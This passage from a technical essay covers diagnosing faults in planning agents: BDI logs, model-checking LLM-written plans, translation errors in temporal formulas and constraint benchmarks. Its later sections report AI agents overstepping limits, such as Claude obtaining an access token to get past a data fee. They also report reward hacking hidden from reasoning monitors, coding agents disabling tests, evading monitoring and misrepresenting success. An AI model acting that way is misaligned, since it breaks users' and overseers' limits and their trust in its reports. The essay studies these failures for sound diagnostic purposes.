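The fifth fault may be someone's deliberate decision. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues treat norms as flexible constraints that an agent can violate. With the invented scores used earlier, for example, the agent deleted the file once the tape drive broke and Compress was unavailable. The program worked as designed, and the owner has to reconsider the scores. But if Compress was available, the scores don't explain the choice, because compressing the file would have scored higher.

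The agent may also have had the right goal, true beliefs and an accurate action model but, like an ordinary BDI interpreter, never used them together to check the plan. The log would then contain the goal and the selection of Delete, with no predicted violation between them. The repair is to add one of the checks described in earlier sections.

One loss can have several causes. If the agent lacked the avoidance goal and also wrongly believed there was a backup, restoring the goal alone wouldn't save the file. After correcting one fault, the investigator should rerun the decision from the logged state to see whether the agent still chooses Delete. The rerun requires a log of the decision itself. A language model's written reasoning may not be such a log, as the next section explains.

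### When a correct trace is too long or too technical

A complete and accurate log may be useless to the person who needs it. Koeman and colleagues' agents generated about 100 events a second. Davies and Esfandiari object that answering one question at a time can also make the user follow a long chain before reaching the decisive factor. In Winikoff's experiment, even an explanation of a few lines could reduce people's confidence in a system that had acted correctly.

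This is a good reason to show the owner only part of the log, but the full log is still worth keeping because the programmer needs details that the owner doesn't, such as the line of code that added a belief. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) adapts methods for debugging agent programs to answer questions from a robot's users. For paper.tex, the owner could receive a single sentence, such as "The agent believed there was a copy on tape because the copy command had finished", with the option to ask more.

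Someone still has to choose what goes into that sentence. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, note that not every logged belief or goal helps to explain an action. A contrastive question narrows the choice but can remove the wrong factor, as the pancake example shows. After a loss, it is safer to start with the five questions above, because none requires guessing which alternative the owner had in mind.

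The user studies also did not test whether explanations helped people find a fault, which is what an investigator needs. They measured which explanations people preferred, understood or trusted. Sado and colleagues describe research in which the explanations users considered good did not necessarily help them predict a system's behavior. A better test would give people logs from agents with each of the five faults and count how often they chose the right repair. An explanation that increased trust in a faulty agent would count as a failure.

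## Checking plans written by language models

The methods described so far rely on goals, plans and effects that a program stores explicitly. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, doesn't store them in a form that a checker can read. Given the instruction "free some disk space, but don't lose any files", it may reply with a plan in English. Or it may act one step at a time, calling a tool such as a file manager, reading the result and then deciding what to do next. Before a model checker can examine either kind of behavior, someone has to supply three things:

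- a formal model of the plan, with states and transitions;
- a property that expresses the instruction, such as G not-x for "do not bring about x";
- an action model with the preconditions and effects of each tool.

A language model can also write all of these. The checker then searches what the language model wrote, so even a correct search can produce a wrong verdict if the translation contains a mistake.

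### From a text plan to a graph of states

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate a plan into a Kripke structure, the standard kind of state graph for model checking. A Kripke structure has a finite set of states S, a set of initial states S₀, a set of permitted transitions R, and a labeling L that gives the facts true in each state. The language model writes the structure in the input language of the model checker NuSMV.

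Suppose the plan is "Copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it from the disk." The translation has four steps:

1. *Facts become variables.* Each can be true or false: the file is on the disk, the file is on tape, and disk use is below 90%.
2. *The starting situation becomes the initial state.* The file is on the disk, and the other two variables are false.
3. *Actions become transitions.* If the file is on the disk, copying makes "on tape" true. If the file is on the disk, deleting makes "on disk" false and "disk use below 90%" true.
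4. *A stage variable puts the actions in order.* Copying happens at stage 0 and deleting at stage 1.

The result is a single path of three states. The file is first only on the disk, then on both the disk and the tape, then only on the tape.

Ramani and colleagues check whether a plan reaches its goal, so their property is F(goal). In this example, that would be *F (disk use below 90%)*. Delete also satisfies this property, so the designer needs to add *G (paper.tex is on tape or on the disk)*.

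NuSMV then uses bounded model checking, which looks for a counterexample of at most a chosen length k. It builds the formula

Init(s₀) and Trans(s₀, s₁) and … and Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and not-Prop(s₀, …, sₖ).

A solution is a run that begins in an initial state, makes only permitted transitions and breaks the property. For G not-x, the last part of the formula requires x to be true in at least one state. Archive-then-delete has no solution with k = 2, so the plan passes. For Delete, the solver finds a solution with k = 1.

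The bound is harmless for a fixed text plan, because the plan's length is known and k can cover all of it.

### How a mistranslation changes the verdict

A wrong translation can make a harmful plan pass or a safe plan fail. The table gives six possible mistakes in the disk example, the first four in the property and the last two in the model of the plan.

| Mistake | What the checker receives | Result |
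|---|---|---|
| "never" becomes "at some point" | F (on tape or on disk) | Delete passes |
| part of the condition is missing | G (on disk) | Archive-then-delete fails |
| a bracket is in the wrong place | (G deleting) → on tape | Delete passes |
| the property uses a fact that no action changes | G not-lost | Delete passes |
| deleting has no effect on the file | a model in which the file stays on the disk | Delete passes |
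| copying has no effect on the tape | a model in which the tape stays empty | Archive-then-delete fails |

In the third row, the designer wanted *G (deleting → on tape)*, which means that whenever the agent deletes the file, there is a copy on tape. With the bracket moved, the formula means that *if the agent is always deleting*, there is a copy on tape. No plan consists entirely of deleting, so the formula is true of every plan. In the fourth row, the property and the model are each reasonable, but the property refers to "lost" while the actions change only "on disk" and "on tape".

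A translator that tends to leave out effects is more dangerous for avoidance goals than for achievement goals. When the property is F(goal), leaving out an effect that the goal needs makes a good plan fail the check, and the designer will probably notice. When the property is G not-x, leaving out the effect that causes x lets a harmful plan pass, and nobody has a reason to look again.

### How often the verdict is right

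Ramani and colleagues tested their method on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems described in English. The only task was to decide whether each plan was valid. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, one worked example of a translation. For comparison, they asked each model to judge the plans without a model checker.

| Model | Method | Correct verdicts | Passed plans that were valid | Valid plans that passed | No usable verdict |
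|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translate and check | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | judge directly | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | translate and check | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | judge directly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% |

The first three percentages in each row exclude plans for which the checker gave no usable verdict. If we count those plans as mistakes, GPT-5's accuracy with the checker falls to about 89%.

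On this task, adding a model checker made both language models less accurate, and GPT-5 took about three times as long. The reason to use it anyway is that, unlike a direct judgment, it provides a formal model that a person can inspect and a counterexample when a check fails. But inspecting the formal model is only useful if it describes the right plan, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

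About one in every 180 plans that GPT-5 passed was invalid. We shouldn't expect the same rate for avoidance goals, because these properties all had the form F(goal), where a forgotten effect tends to cause a false alarm. PlanBench also describes each action's preconditions and effects in the text, so the language model only had to translate an action model it was given. For an agent with real tools, the hard part may be learning what its actions do, such as that copying paper.tex to tape overwrites thesis.tex.

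### Translating "do not x"

Other work studies only the translation of English requirements into temporal formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in formulas that language models got wrong. Some formulas had more than one error.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| left out part of the requirement | 32 |
| formulated a basic fact wrongly | 29 |
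| could be true even when the system violates the requirement | 23 |
| lacked a temporal operator | 18 |
| defined facts that the formula never used | 12 |
| wrote a basic fact in the negative | 8 |
| added an implication that the requirement didn't contain | 7 |
| misused an operator | 6 |
| had incorrect syntax | 2 |

The third row is the false pass described above. Only two of the 137 errors were syntax errors, the kind a program detects most easily.

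Automatic filters can catch a little more than bad syntax. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose filter rejects formulas that are always true or never true. In its tests, 72.2% of the formulas differed in meaning from the correct one, and the filter caught 28.4% of these. About half of all the formulas were therefore wrong but passed the filter. One of the paper's examples is a misplaced bracket, which gives *(p U q) → r* instead of *p U (q → r)*. Stronger language models should make fewer such mistakes, but this kind of filter will still miss most of those that remain, because a wrong formula usually makes sense as a requirement for something else.

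A person who knows what the instruction means can catch these errors. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a planning tool in which a language model fits each of the user's rules into a template for one type of temporal constraint. The tool then translates the result back into English, and the user confirms it before a model checker tests the plan. This works if the English version lets the user see how the formal rule differs from what they meant. "The file is on tape or on the disk at some point" looks wrong to most people, but they might accept "the file is always on the disk" without noticing that it forbids archiving.

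It would also help to test the formula on a few plans whose verdicts are already known. A correct formula for paper.tex has to reject Delete and accept Archive-then-delete. Each of the six mistakes in the table gives the wrong verdict for at least one of these plans. The test takes little work, but someone has to think of a harmful plan first, and the test can't find an effect that person doesn't know about.

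### Plans that must satisfy temporal constraints

A benchmark can avoid the translation problem by starting with a formal planning problem and turning it into English. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does this with templates. A language model reads the English and writes a plan, and an ordinary program checks the plan against the formal version. The formal version specifies the exact constraints and action effects, so the check doesn't depend on a language model's understanding.

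The benchmark also tests interference directly by adding constraints that block the easiest plan. In one problem, the agent has to reach a red ball in another room, which takes four actions if it goes through a green door. The program then requires the green door to stay locked. It also requires the agent to visit a certain room and to have a purple box in another room at that time or later. The shortest plan now has 14 actions. Before giving the problem to a language model, the program confirms that a solution still exists, so a failure can't be due to a goal-level conflict.

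Mantenoglou and colleagues used five environments, including block stacking, package delivery and household tasks, with up to ten constraints per problem. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often found the shortest plan when there were few constraints, but their performance fell sharply as constraints were added. These are the results for OpenAI's o3 on the block-stacking problems.

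| Constraints | Shortest valid plan found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

With ten constraints, most of the language models usually failed to produce a valid plan, even a longer one. Models that don't write out their reasoning typically failed with more than one constraint.

Only some of the errors in the invalid plans were constraint violations. In the red-ball problem, DeepSeek's R1 violated the constraint about the purple box. The other two models lost track of the state. o3 tried to pick up a box that the agent wasn't facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put an object down where there was a door. Stating the constraints more clearly might help R1 but wouldn't help the other two, and a checker that reports only "invalid" wouldn't show this difference.

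These figures overstate how badly the models handle avoidance goals. Many of the constraints require the agent to do something, not avoid something. Extra constraints also make the shortest plan longer, and long plans are harder to get right even without constraints. The models date from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so a current model would probably do better on the same problems. The benchmark can generate harder problems, and it creates and checks a problem about ten times faster than a language model solves one.

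Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, found a similar effect with constraints written by people. They tested four reasoning models on four datasets, both as planners and as translators into four formal languages. Adding a one-sentence constraint consistently halved performance. A constraint that makes planning harder may also make the translation less reliable, and so weaken the checker when the designer needs it most.

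### Agents that decide one step at a time

An agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one has no complete plan to translate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes two ways to build a Kripke structure for such an agent. In both, a state includes the task's progress, the agent's memory, its earlier tool calls, and facts such as "personal data is exposed".

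The structure can be built from a record of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This covers a single run, so it can't rule out a violation in the next one. The structure can also be defined in advance, with the language model allowed to make any available choice at each point. If the property holds for that structure, it holds whatever the language model writes. The survey's example of the second approach is AgentProof, which turns each safety policy into an automaton and runs it side by side with the graph of the agent's workflow.

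For the disk agent, a designer could draw a workflow that makes the delete tool available only after another tool has read the tape back and found paper.tex on it. If the tools work as described, the language model then cannot cause the file to be lost.

This guarantee depends on giving the agent a short list of narrow tools. Many agents have a tool that can run any command on a computer, and so can change almost anything. If the action model lists every possible effect of that tool, every workflow that includes it fails the check, while listing only the intended effects lets harmful commands pass. The designer could instead classify each command just before it runs, but that requires predicting what the command will do, which is the original problem.

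### A data request that went around a fee

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's language model, Claude, acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In one group of cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that all the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and didn't name the organizations involved.

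Later that month, Anthropic confirmed a case that fits this description. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports that Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project. The state of Georgia charges for access to some of its vote counts, but an old version of a state website issued access tokens to visitors. Claude requested a token without being asked to and used it to get the data. It did not access or change individual voter records, and Anthropic has since added measures to block such actions.

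The achievement goal was to collect the data, and Claude needed the token to access it. A check on the plan could easily have missed the problem. The restriction seems to have come from the website and not from the user's instructions, so translating the instructions would not have produced an avoidance goal. Even with the property "never obtain paid data without paying", the action model would have had to include the fact that the data normally cost money. If it included only the fact that requesting a token gives the agent a token, the plan would have passed.

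A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The agent may have faced a goal-level conflict, with no permitted plan for its task. If so, it should have reported the conflict so that someone could pay the fee or change the task. Anthropic thinks that stating the targets and permitted actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures in its evaluations, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

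A record of tool calls shows that Claude requested the token, but not which of the five faults in the previous section was responsible. Claude may never have treated the fee as a restriction, or it may have recognized the restriction and ranked the task above it. To tell these apart, an investigator would naturally read what the model wrote before it acted.

### Whether written reasoning explains the choice

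Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Like the log of a BDI agent, this text may mention goals, beliefs and alternatives. But a BDI interpreter selects a plan by testing the beliefs that appear in its log, so those beliefs determined the choice. A language model's chain of thought can leave out factors that affected its action, and can include reasons that had no effect on it.

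Training can widen this gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report on a Google training run that penalized a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also called reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. It was a small run, separate from any production model. Over the course of training:

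- words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one small run.

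Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had become rarer. An investigator could make the same mistake about paper.tex. If the reasoning doesn't mention the risk of losing the file, the model may have overlooked the risk or taken it into account without writing about it.

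An agent can also mention a restriction in its reasoning and then violate it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. In some of the severe cases, an agent wrote that it shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them. The written reasoning shows that the agent had information about the restriction, but not why the restriction didn't affect its choice.

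Other evidence suggests that the reasoning is useful. In another of Zhang's sessions, an agent told its user that it had converted a set of tests, but wrote in its reasoning, more accurately, that it had removed one of them. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring written reasoning has proven effective for detecting misbehavior, but could become less so with different training methods or larger models. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

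That last result suggests that a written trace is more trustworthy when the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. A model that has to schedule 14 actions around three constraints probably needs to work through them in writing, so an investigator can learn a lot from the text. But deleting a large file to free disk space takes almost no thought, so the model could choose Delete without writing anything about backups, even though the investigator most needs to understand that decision.

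An investigator can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the circumstance it cites and running the model again. This is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioral definition of intention, which depends on whether a choice changes when the circumstances do. Anthropic used such a test in a 2026 investigation of security incidents, editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model's output acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, but the model still took the harmful actions, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain what it did.

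Suppose the disk agent wrote, "There is a copy on tape, so it is safe to delete the file." The investigator can change the earlier tool result to show a blank tape, remove the sentence, and let the model continue. A language model may respond differently each time, so the investigator needs to run each version many times. If the agent deletes the file much less often when the tape is blank, its belief about the backup influenced its choice. If it deletes the file just as often, the backup was not the reason, and correcting the agent's information about the tape won't prevent similar deletions.
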